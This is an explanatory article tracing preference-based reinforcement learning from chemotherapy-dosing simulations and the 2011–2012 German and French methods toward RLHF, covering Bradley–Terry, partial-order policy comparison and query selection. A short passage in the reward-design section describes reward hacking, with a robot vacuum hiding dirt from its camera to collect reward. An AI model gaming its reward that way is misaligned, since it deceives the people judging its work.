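# Preference-based reinforcement learning, from its 2011–2012 origins to large language models

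## Reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides how many points each outcome is worth, and the program learns to collect as many as it can. Small research groups in Germany and France named and formalised the preference-based version in 2011 and 2012. Researchers combined it with deep neural networks in 2017, and it later became widely known as a way to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

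### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and can be explained with one example. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng looked for good chemotherapy schedules by letting a program treat simulated patients for six months each. In their model, a patient's *state* at the start of a month is two numbers, the size of the tumour and the toxicity the drug has caused. The *action* is the dose for that month, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest acceptable dose. A high dose shrinks the tumour and raises the toxicity, and a low dose does the opposite.

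The program that picks the doses is the *agent*, and its rule for picking them in each state is its *policy*. Examples of policies are "half a dose every month" and "a full dose until the tumour is gone, then nothing". Following a policy with one patient produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the first month to the last. One simulated patient began with a tumour of size 1.05 and a toxicity of 0.30. Under the learned policy, this patient received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00. The tumour disappeared in the third month, and the remaining doses were close to zero.

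To learn such a policy the agent needs a *reward*, a number that it receives after each action. Zhao and colleagues gave 15 points for a cure, −60 for a death, and 5, 0 or −5 depending on how the tumour and the toxicity had changed over the month. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the cancer study it was 1, so the sixth month counted as much as the first. The probability of death in the simulation rises with tumour size and toxicity, but whether a patient dies is random, so two patients who start out identical can have different outcomes under the same policy. The agent therefore maximises the *expected return*, the average return over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

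One way to estimate an expected return is to simulate it. Take a patient in a chosen state, give a chosen dose, follow the policy for the remaining months and add up the rewards. Each simulated run of this kind is a *roll-out*. Ten roll-outs that begin with a dose of 1.0 and ten that begin with 0.4 give a rough idea of which dose is better in that state. (Zhao and colleagues used another technique, Q-learning, which fits a function that predicts the expected return of each dose in each state. They fitted theirs to the records of 1,000 simulated patients.)

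On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy left a lower total of tumour size plus toxicity than any of ten constant doses, and more of the patients survived. It did not beat every constant dose on tumour size alone, or on toxicity alone. It balanced the two, and the balance depended on the points, under which four cure bonuses cancel one death. Zhao and colleagues chose −60 for death because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials and death should carry a high penalty, but that reasoning would support −100 equally well. They admitted that it was "unclear" how other numbers would change the resulting treatments.

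### Why rewards are hard to write

The −60 is an example of a more general problem, which is that designers find rewards hard to get right. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four reasons for this.

One is *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the job. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt, so it earns as much by covering the dirt as by removing it.

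Another is *reward shaping*. A reward has to define the goal and usually also guide the agent towards it. If the only points in the cancer example came from cures and deaths, the agent would have little to learn from in the months before either happened. The 5s and −5s provide feedback during those months, but they also count towards the total, so badly chosen ones can pull the policy away from the goal.

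Some tasks also seem to require *infinite rewards*, and Wirth and colleagues cite the cancer study as an example. If avoiding a death matters more than anything else, the reward for a death should be minus infinity. But every simulated patient has some chance of dying under every policy, so every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity, and the agent could not distinguish good policies from bad ones. The designer therefore has to choose a finite number, and any finite number is arbitrary.

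The last difficulty is the *trade-off between objectives*. When several things matter, the designer must assign weights to them, often without knowing the right ones, and then try different settings until the behaviour looks acceptable. This problem persists. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward function from earlier work in which the penalty for killing one healthy cell equals the reward for killing five cancer cells, and each extra gray of radiation must kill 250 more cancer cells to offset its penalty. The stakes are still mostly theoretical. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a 2026 review, describes reinforcement learning as less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and several of its examples of dosing and scheduling rely on simulated patients or tumours.

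People need to know less to compare two outcomes than to assign them numerical rewards. A doctor who doesn't know whether a death should count as −60 or −600 can still say which of two courses of treatment went better. She has to weigh the smaller tumour against the sicker patient, but she does it for a concrete case and never has to state an exchange rate. Whether comparisons help with reward hacking is less clear. A judge who sees only the picture from a robot vacuum cleaner's camera may well prefer the run in which the robot covered up the dirt.

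The same motive applies to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has one right answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can choose the better of two such poems, even though nobody can write down a formula for what makes it better.

### Preference learning

By 2010 a subfield of machine learning already dealt with data of this kind. In *Preference Learning*, the book they edited that year, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe its task as learning models from observed preferences to predict new ones. Search engines are a typical application. A user who clicks on one result and skips its neighbours has in effect ranked the clicked page above the others without scoring any of them.

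Much of the field is about ranking. In *object ranking*, the program learns to put a set of things in order, such as the pages that match a query. In *label ranking*, it learns to order a fixed set of options differently for each case, such as the same holiday apartments for different customers. Ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking, since naming one correct label amounts to preferring it to all the others. Label ranking also fits reinforcement learning, with states as the cases and the available actions as the options. A program that ranks the actions in every state has a policy, because it can always take the top-ranked action.

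### What the judge compares

In reinforcement learning, a judge can compare actions, states or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues point out that this choice affects how the work is divided between the judge and the algorithm.

Suppose the doctor compares actions, judging for example that a dose of 0.7 is better than a dose of 0.4 for this patient this month. The algorithm's task is then easy, because it only has to take the preferred action in each state and generalise to states it has not met. The doctor's judgment is harder to make, because it is useful only if it accounts for everything that will follow from the dose, including the later doses. If she means only that the patient will feel better next week, the algorithm cannot weigh that gain against the effects in later months.

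Comparing states is slightly easier for her because she no longer has to tell apart two doses for the same patient. Instead, she judges that a small tumour with high toxicity is better than a large tumour with low toxicity. She still has to predict how each patient will fare from there. The algorithm now needs information about which actions lead to which states before it can turn her answers into a policy.

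With trajectories, the judge sees two complete courses of treatment and says which she prefers. She doesn't have to predict anything, which is probably why trajectory preferences are the most widely used kind. A person who chooses between two complete answers from a language model is also comparing trajectories. But the algorithm must then work out which of the six doses made one course better, a difficulty known as the *temporal credit assignment problem*. This is harder if the two patients were not equally ill at the start, because the preference may then reflect that difference rather than the treatment. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states.

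Trajectory preferences are also the most general kind. A preference between two actions is a preference between two one-step trajectories, and state preferences translate similarly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges are not perfectly consistent. Shown the same two treatments on different days, a doctor may choose differently, and two doctors may disagree. Most methods therefore assume that each behaviour has a *utility*, a number that is higher for better behaviours, and that the judge usually but not always picks the behaviour with the higher utility. The commonest way to make "usually" precise is the Bradley–Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

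P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1, the difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the judge should prefer A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99. In practice, the utilities are estimated from the judge's choices. If the judge chose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the utilities that best fit the data are about 1 apart.

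Adding 10 to both utilities makes them 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point of the scale, and a utility of 12 means nothing on its own. Doubling the original utilities to 4 and 2, however, raises the probability to about 0.88, so the size of the gap measures how reliably the judge chooses one behaviour over the other.

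The model is much older than machine learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, from people's comparisons of specimens. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952. Thurstone's version uses the normal distribution instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. The two produce nearly identical estimates, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which gives easier computation as one reason to prefer Bradley–Terry.

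The Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive about people's preferences than its formula may suggest, because it requires odds to multiply. If the odds are 2.7 to 1 that a judge prefers A to B, and 2.7 to 1 that she prefers B to C, then they must be about 7.3 to 1 that she prefers A to C. No set of utilities can make the model fit a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The problem of infinite rewards also arises when learning from comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the estimated utilities are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, at least one item in each group has won against an item in the other. A doctor who always prefers a treatment that the patient survives to one that ends in death breaks this condition. The utility gap that best fits her answers is infinite, so the designer again needs a way to keep it finite, such as a penalty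 on large utilities.

### What a method learns from comparisons

Wirth and colleagues sort the field's methods by whether they learn a model of the preference relation, a utility function, or a policy directly.

A *preference model* predicts which of two actions the judge would prefer in a given state. Four possible doses make six pairs, so one can train a small classifier for each pair, let each classifier vote for a dose, and give the dose with the most votes. This method doesn't require estimating a numerical value for any dose.

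A *utility function* assigns a number to each trajectory, often by summing numbers for the individual steps. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it in place of the missing reward. It can also score new trajectories without further questions to the judge, which is especially useful when the judge is a busy doctor. However, any error in the estimated utility carries over into the policy. A fixed function may also be the wrong target. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, whereas people's preferences, as Lambert notes, drift with experience. A single utility scale also requires that the judge can compare every pair of trajectories, a requirement that the formal framework of 2012 dropped.

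*Learning a policy directly* skips both intermediate models. One early algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, shows the judge trajectories from two of them at a time, and builds new candidates from the winners. This avoids errors in estimating utility, but each new pair of policies needs new comparisons, so the judge has to answer many questions. Another early method can reuse old comparisons, but it needs a measure of how similar two trajectories are, and for many tasks nobody knows how to define one.

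*Inverse reinforcement learning* also needs no hand-written reward, but it infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations of the task. In PbRL, the expert only judges what the agent has done. Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning closely related to the reward models used for language models, and finds that the RLHF literature seldom mentions it.

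## The 2012 framework: preferences as a partial order

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, the editors of *Preference Learning*, set out with Weiwei Cheng and Sang-Hyeun Park to combine that field with reinforcement learning. In 2011 Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, presented an algorithm and two experiments. The same four researchers published a longer version in 2012, which added the formal framework that allows some behaviours to be incomparable. (A French group that also published its first method in 2011 inferred a hidden utility instead.)

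### Chess annotations

The motivating example in the 2012 version is chess. Annotators mark moves with six standard symbols, from "!!" for an excellent move down to "??" for a blunder. In one annotated game, Black moves a pawn to g6, which the annotator marks "?". The annotator also marks two alternatives, "?!" for moving a pawn to a5 and "??" for capturing on c2. These marks rank three actions in the same state without giving any of them a value.

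Annotators also mark positions on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The mark for a move does not determine the mark for the position. The only move that avoids immediate defeat may deserve "!!" even if the position stays bad, and a player who misses a checkmate has made a bad move but may still be winning. An eighth symbol, ∞, means that the evaluation is unclear. An annotator who writes ∞, unlike one who marks equal chances, declines to place the position on the scale.

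Databases contain many games annotated in this way. Until then, chess programs that learned by reinforcement learning had trained by playing themselves and had not used these annotated games.

### Better, equal or incomparable

The framework starts from a relation between trajectories. A ⪰ B means that A is at least as good as B. The relation is transitive, so A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C imply A ⪰ C, but for some pairs it may hold in neither direction. This gives three cases besides "B is better":

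- A is *strictly preferred* to B if A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not.
- A and B are *indifferent* if both hold.
- A and B are *incomparable* if neither holds.

A relation of this kind is a partial order if tied trajectories count as one. Strictly speaking, it is a preorder, because different trajectories can tie. Ordinary reinforcement learning always produces a total order, because it compares trajectories by their returns, and any two real numbers can be compared.

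Incomparability is different from a tie. Suppose three patients survive treatment: A with toxicity 1 and tumour size 2, B with toxicity 2 and tumour size 1, and C with toxicity 1 and tumour size 1.5. A doctor who refuses to trade toxicity against tumour size cannot compare A with B, but prefers C to A because C has a smaller tumour and the same toxicity. If A and B were tied, she would also have to prefer C to B. But C and B are incomparable too, so a single number per patient cannot represent her preferences.

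### From trajectories to policies

An agent needs preferences between policies, and each policy can produce many trajectories with different probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns each trajectory a number and averages the numbers. The 2012 framework has no numbers to average, so it compares policies by *stochastic dominance*.

For outcomes in a total order, one policy dominates another if, whatever outcome x one picks, it has at least as high a chance of producing x or something better. The definition uses only the ranking. To extend it to partial orders, the researchers adopted a proposal that Massey had made in 1987. Write x↑ for the set that contains x and everything at least as good as x. Such a set is an *increasing set*, meaning that it already includes everything better than any of its members. Then

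policy P dominates policy Q if P(x↑) ≥ Q(x↑) for every trajectory x

where P(x↑) is the probability that P produces a trajectory in the set.

Suppose there are four outcomes. Outcome a is better than b and c, which are incomparable with each other but both better than d. Policy 1 produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for policy 2, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for policy 3.

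| Increasing set | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or better: {a} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b or better: {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c or better: {a, c} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| d or better: {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy 1 dominates policy 2, because its probability is higher in the first two rows and equal in the others. It does not dominate policy 3, which has a higher probability of c or better. Policy 3 does not dominate policy 1 either, so the two are incomparable. The better choice between them depends on how much someone values each outcome, which the order leaves out. Someone who values c almost as much as a, and b much less, should choose policy 3, while someone who values b and c equally should choose policy 1.

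Preferences over trajectories can be extended to policies in other ways. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz published a year later, lists the simplest, which requires every trajectory of one policy to be at least as good as every trajectory of the other. This works if each policy produces the same trajectory every time it runs. But if every policy has some chance of taking every action, no policy is preferred to another.

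The choice of increasing sets also matters more than the 2012 version suggests, which calls its own "one reasonable choice". *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares three of Massey's definitions on the same four-outcome order. In its example, a cautious policy produces b, c and d with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a risky policy produces a, b and d with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

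Under the 2012 definition, which Rahmani and colleagues call the *weak* order, the risky policy dominates because it has a better chance of a, and the two policies have equal chances of "b or better" (0.5) and "c or better" (0.3). The definition leaves out the chance of avoiding d, which is 0.8 for the cautious policy and only 0.5 for the risky one. The *weak\** order includes this chance but leaves out the chance of reaching a, so the cautious policy dominates. Under the *strong* order, which uses every increasing set, the two policies are incomparable.

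The three definitions agree for total orders. For partial orders, only the strong definition guarantees that its ranking of two policies holds under every set of utilities consistent with the preferences, but it leaves more pairs of policies undecided.

### When several policies are optimal

With a partial order, there may be no single best policy. In this framework, a policy is *optimal* if no other policy dominates it. If policies 1, 2 and 3 were the only ones available, policies 1 and 3 would both be optimal, and neither would be ranked above the other.

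It then defines an action as optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. To find the second-best actions, one removes the optimal policies and looks for undominated ones among the rest. Repeating this ranks all the actions in a state.

This definition has a weakness, because actions from different optimal policies may not fit together. Imagine a treatment of two months in which the agent knows only which month it is. In the first month a gentle dose adds 0 to toxicity and 2 to the final tumour size, and a strong dose adds 1 and 0. In the second month a gentle dose adds 0 and 1, and a strong dose adds 2 and 0. The totals for toxicity and tumour size are:

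| First month | Second month | Toxicity | Tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | gentle | 0 | 3 |
| strong | strong | 3 | 0 |
| strong | gentle | 1 | 1 |
| gentle | strong | 2 | 2 |

The first three policies are optimal, so a gentle dose in the first month is an optimal action, and so is a strong dose in the second. Combining these actions gives the fourth policy, which is worse than the third on both criteria. An agent that changed one month's dose at a time would find no improvement on the fourth policy, because each change leads to the first or second policy, and both are incomparable with the fourth.

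The 2012 version did not establish when good local choices produce a good policy. The researchers could still build an algorithm because theirs estimates preferences between actions directly from simulated trajectories.

### Preference-based policy iteration

The algorithm modifies *approximate policy iteration*, which Lagoudakis and Parr turned into a classification problem in 2003. Their method simulates every action in each sampled state and looks for one significantly better than all the others. If it finds one, the state and that action become a training example. A classifier then learns from these examples to predict the best action in other states, and its predictions are the next policy.

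The preference-based version works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of states and start with a random policy.
2. In each sampled state, run roll-outs for pairs of actions. Each roll-out begins with one of the two actions and then follows the current policy.
3. Test whether one action did significantly better than the other. If it did, record the preference. If not, record nothing for this pair.
4. Train a label ranker on the recorded preferences, so that it can rank the actions in any state.
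5. Take the top-ranked action in each state as the new policy, and return to step 2. Stop when the policy no longer changes much, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The label ranker uses *learning by pairwise comparison*, which trains one classifier for each pair of actions and ranks the actions by their total weighted votes. If a classifier gives a dose of 0.4 a score of 0.8 against a dose of 0.7, the first dose receives 0.8 of a vote and the second receives 0.2. Seventeen actions need 136 classifiers, so the method is poorly suited to problems with very many actions.

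Suppose a state has four possible actions, and the roll-outs show that the first is better than the third and the second is better than the fourth, but not whether the first or the second is best. Lagoudakis and Parr's method discards the state, while the preference-based method keeps both comparisons.

Step 3 depends on the available feedback. If the simulator supplies rewards, the algorithm can compare average returns. If it supplies only preferences, the algorithm runs the two actions in pairs, counts how often each one wins, and applies a *sign test*, which checks whether the wins are too uneven to be explained by chance.

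Wirth and Fürnkranz treat counting wins as a separate way to compare policies from stochastic dominance, and point out that it can produce cycles. If one draws independent trajectories from the cautious and the risky policy above, the cautious one wins 40% of the time and the risky one 34%, with the remaining pairs tied or incomparable. The win count therefore favours the cautious policy, even though the risky one dominates it under the framework's definition. The theory and the algorithm both use the partial order on trajectories, but they can rank policies differently.

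### Pendulum and mountain car

The first experiment used two standard control problems to test whether comparisons between mediocre actions are worth keeping. In the *inverted pendulum*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and a policy succeeds if the pole stays up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. In *mountain car*, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a valley, and a policy succeeds if the car gets out in fewer than 75 steps.

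Both problems normally have three actions, such as left, right and no force. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions. With a finer division, neighbouring actions are more alike, so it is harder to prove that one of them is best.

The researchers compared Lagoudakis and Parr's method, the preference-based method, and an intermediate one that trained a label ranker but used only comparisons with a clear best action. The intermediate method let them tell whether an improvement came from the label ranker or from the additional comparisons. For each task they tried 75 combinations of the number of states, the number of roll-outs and the significance level, and ran each combination ten times.

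As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate of both baselines fell, while that of the preference-based method stayed about the same. It also usually needed fewer simulated actions to reach a given success rate. Since the intermediate method declined too, the label ranker alone does not explain the result. The researchers' figures for the share of sampled states that produced any training data suggest the reason:

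| Number of actions | Pendulum: clear best action needed | Pendulum: any clear pair | Mountain car: clear best action needed | Mountain car: any clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 23% | 51% |
| 9 | 27% | 78% | 15% | 54% |

With nine actions, the baselines discarded almost three quarters of the pendulum states and 85% of the mountain car states.

This is good evidence that comparisons can make better use of simulated data, but not evidence about learning without rewards. Both tasks had numeric rewards, which the original method required, and the algorithm derived its preferences from average returns.

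They also tried comparing only two random actions in each state but visiting more states. With the same number of preferences, the results on the pendulum were about as good. However, this required more simulated actions, because simulating five actions in one state gives up to ten comparisons, whereas two give only one.

### The cancer trial without numeric rewards

The second experiment returned to Zhao and colleagues' simulated patients. Their reward function had needed four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for a death. The preference-based version replaced all of these with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

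- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity over the six months and its final tumour size are both no larger. If each treatment is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

The rule also avoids the problem of infinite rewards, because it ranks survival above death regardless of toxicity and tumour size, without assigning a number to the difference.

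The researchers generated 1,000 patients for training, with random initial tumour sizes and toxicities between 0 and 2. The available doses were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. They left out a dose of zero because doctors commonly continue some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. For each pair of doses in a state, the algorithm compared ten pairs of roll-outs and recorded a preference if a sign test was significant at the 0.1 level. If all ten pairs are comparable, a one-sided test at this level requires at least eight wins.

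Because the sign test counts every win equally, it still implies some trade-off between death and the other outcomes, at a rate nobody chose. A pair of roll-outs in which one patient dies and the other survives counts as one win, and so does a pair in which both survive but one has a slightly smaller tumour and slightly lower toxicity. A dose that causes a few more deaths can therefore still win if it does slightly better on both measures in most of the other pairs.

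The researchers tested the learned policy on 200 new patients against the four constant doses and a policy that picked a random dose every month. No policy was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. This is a weak result for the learned policy, since it was also true of random dosing. A stricter test adds mixtures, which assign each patient at random to one of the four constant doses. At least one mixture beat random dosing on both measures, but none beat the learned policy on both.

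The 2012 version added a comparison of death rates. The researchers calculated each patient's probability of surviving all six months and ranked the six policies by that probability. The learned policy had the best average rank. The differences were significant at the 0.05 level in a Nemenyi test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment policy from a partial order, but average ranks do not show how many deaths the policy would prevent. The comparison also left out the policy that Zhao and colleagues had learned with numeric rewards, so it did not test whether an agent learns a better policy from a partial order than from rewards that include the disputed −60.

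### What was missing, and what came later

The algorithm computed all the preferences in these experiments without asking a person, using rewards in the control tasks and the rule in the cancer trial. A doctor cannot provide as many comparisons as a simulator can. Four doses form six pairs, so comparing each pair ten times takes 60 comparisons for a single state in a single round.

Wirth and Fürnkranz also criticised the algorithm for needing so many evaluations, since each preference gives information about only one pair of actions in one state. They described their own newer algorithm, which uses one preference to update several states by estimating how likely each choice was to have caused the result. But it stored the states in a table and could not generalise to new ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human judges on a larger scale. They trained reward predictors for Atari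 games and simulated robots on human comparisons of trajectory segments, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.

The algorithm also needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state. A simulated patient can be returned to the third month of treatment to try another dose, but a real patient cannot. Methods that learn a reward from finished trajectories do not need such a simulator, because the agent only has to act from its usual starting point and someone compares the results afterwards.

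Even the chess example did not fit the algorithm, which generates new comparisons for its current policy, while the annotations concern games that people have already played. Roll-outs with a weak policy are also unreliable in chess. In 2012 the researchers were still working on combining annotations with roll-outs.

The deepest gap was the lack of a preference-based *Bellman equation*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this equation defines the value V of a state s by the values of the states that can follow it:

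V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(next state) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward. With this equation, an agent that knows the value of next month's states can choose this month's dose without simulating the whole treatment. A ranking of those states is not enough. Suppose one dose leads to the best state or the worst state with equal probability, and another always leads to a state in between. The ranking does not determine which dose is better, because that depends on how much the states differ in value. The researchers wanted a preference-based version of Q-learning and said that a preference-based equivalent of this equation was missing.

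Most later work avoided the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to learn a stand-in reward from the comparisons. This reward lets the Bellman equation work again, but it also makes every pair of trajectories comparable, so the partial order is lost.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, found a more direct answer for total orders. They start from preferences between probability distributions over trajectories and require these preferences to be *consistent*, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B with a third distribution C is at least as good as the same mixture of A with C. Under these conditions an optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal if, at every point, following it is at least as good as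 taking any other action once and then returning to it. The Bellman equation is a special case of this optimality condition.

Their result covers some goals that no reward function can express, such as maximising the chance of survival and using tumour size only to break ties. It also establishes when good local choices produce a good policy for these orders. But it assumes that any two distributions are comparable, and the two-month treatment shows how step-by-step improvement can stall when they are not. The theorem is about which policies are optimal and does not provide a learning algorithm. Learning over several steps from comparisons alone was still a research topic in 2026, when *Ordinal Credit Assignment* addressed it.

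Rahmani and colleagues solved a related planning problem for partial orders. In their example, a robot bee with a limited battery has to pollinate a garden. Its owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. He can't compare pollinating only tulips with pollinating two kinds of flowers in another order, but he prefers both to the remaining outcomes. They treat the probability of ending in each increasing set as a separate objective, so a standard multi-objective solver can find policies that no other policy dominates. The planner must be given the owner's preferences and the probabilities of the robot's movements in advance, whereas the 2012 algorithm could learn from sampled comparisons.

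## Inferring a hidden utility from comparisons

While the German group worked with rankings alone, a French group assumed that the judge's preferences reflect a numerical score she cannot state, and tried to infer that score from her comparisons. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) applied this idea to swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots carry out a task together.

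An engineer can watch two runs of a robot swarm and decide which was better, even when she cannot write a reward for the single robot or demonstrate its behaviour. She may know what the swarm should achieve but not how each robot has to behave to achieve it, so she cannot specify the reward. To demonstrate the behaviour, she would have to act like a machine with eight infrared sensors and two motors. Simulators are a poor substitute for real robots because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm, and because manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another.

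### The four-step loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the policies she has already seen.
3. The program estimates a utility function from all her rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the estimated utility, and picks one to demonstrate next.

Step 3 requires a description of each run, which Akrour and colleagues based on the robot's log rather than the policy's weights. Each policy was a neural network with 121 weights, and a small change to one weight can change the whole run, so the weights describe behaviour poorly. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, called *sensorimotor states*, without anyone labelling which readings mean a wall or another robot. It then describes a run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state.

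The utility of a run is a weighted sum of these fractions:

u(run) = w₁ · (time in state 1) + w₂ · (time in state 2) + …

A *ranking support vector machine* finds the weights. For every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j, it requires

u(i) − u(j) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

and it chooses the weights that minimise

½ (w₁² + w₂² + …) + C · (sum of all ξᵢⱼ)

The better run should score at least 1 more than the worse one. The variable ξ measures any shortfall, and C sets the penalty per unit. Usually, many sets of weights satisfy the expert's rankings, and the first term selects the smallest.

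Suppose a robot has three sensorimotor states, which an observer would call the corner, the doorway and the lamp. The expert wants it to reach the lamp. In the first run, the robot stays in the corner. In the second, it spends half its time in the corner and half in the doorway, and the expert prefers this run. If C is large, the weights are −1 for the corner, 1 for the doorway and 0 for the lamp, which the robot has not yet reached. In the third run, it spends 20% of its time in the corner, 20% in the doorway and 60% at the lamp. The expert prefers this run to both others, and the weights become −1.56, 0.44 and 1.11.

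The doorway's weight has fallen by more than half, although the expert has not changed her mind. Time there is better than time in the corner but worse than time at the lamp. The weights describe what distinguishes better runs from worse ones among those she has seen, so they can rise or fall as she sees new runs. Akrour and colleagues contrast them with the optimal value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, whose estimate for a state can only rise as the learner finds better policies.

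The zero for the lamp also shows that the estimated utility cannot guide the search alone, because it gives the robot no reason to look for states it has never visited. Step 4 therefore adds a bonus for runs that differ from earlier ones. The bonus grows after a successful demonstration and shrinks after failures.

Although the method was meant to avoid simulators, its developers tested it in one so that others could reproduce the results, with a program in place of the expert. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze, and the program ranked runs higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a version that used the preferences directly, without estimating a utility. In another task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying near each other, and estimating a utility made learning about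 ten times faster.

The robot needed fewer demonstrations because it discarded unpromising policies before the expert saw them. In the maze it tried 70 policies between one demonstration and the next. This advantage disappeared when the program estimated utility from the 121 network weights instead of from behaviour, so the description of the runs mattered as much as the comparisons. The figure of 39 understates the expert's work, because she had to rank each new run against all the earlier ones.

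### Choosing what to ask

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) simplified the question to whether a new run is better than the best one so far. It also chose the new run more carefully, so that it had a good chance of being an improvement and the answer would reveal something about what the expert wants.

Their criterion, the *expected utility of selection*, comes from research on recommender systems and covers both aims. For each utility function that still fits the earlier answers, it takes the utility of whichever run the expert would choose, and then it averages:

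EUS(new run) = average over u of max(u(new run), u(best run so far))

Suppose a doctor's utility is minus a weighted sum of toxicity and tumour size. Her earlier answers leave two equally likely possibilities. Either toxicity has a weight of 0.8 and tumour size 0.2, or the other way round. The program can show her one of three new treatments:

| Treatment | Toxicity | Tumour size | Utility if toxicity matters more | Utility if tumour size matters more | Average utility | Expected utility of selection |
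|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Treatment 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Treatment 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Treatment 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | −0.98 | −1.82 | −1.4 | −0.99 |

Treatment 1 has the highest average utility, but the doctor will prefer it to the best so far under either set of weights, so her answer would reveal nothing about them. Treatment 2 is the best one to ask about. If she prefers it, toxicity matters more to her and she gains a treatment with a utility of −0.4. If she rejects it, tumour size matters more and she keeps the old treatment, with a utility of −1, so the average is −0.7. Treatment 3 would reveal her weights equally well, but she would gain at most 0.02 in utility from it.

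Showing her treatments 1 and 2 together would be slightly better still, with an expected utility of selection of −0.65. APRIL gives up this advantage by always comparing a new run with the best one so far, but the expert then has to watch only one new run per question.

With hundreds of weights, the average can't be computed exactly, so APRIL approximates it by training two support vector machines, one as if the expert had preferred the new run and the other as if she had rejected it. Each solution represents all the utility functions consistent with that answer, and counts for more if it fits the rankings with smaller weights and shortfalls. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, this approximation chose good questions, but its advantage over random questions disappeared as the number of dimensions grew.

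Akrour and colleagues then used a 12-month version of Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation. A program again judged the comparisons, and it preferred the treatment with the smaller sum of final toxicity and final tumour size. APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons, while inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert's demonstration and needed only two rounds. In the mountain car task, APRIL also took about 15 comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning took seven rounds. Giving 15 yes-or-no answers is far less work than designing a reward, but this judge was easy to learn from because it always weighed toxicity against tumour size in the same way and never made a mistake.

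### Judges who make mistakes

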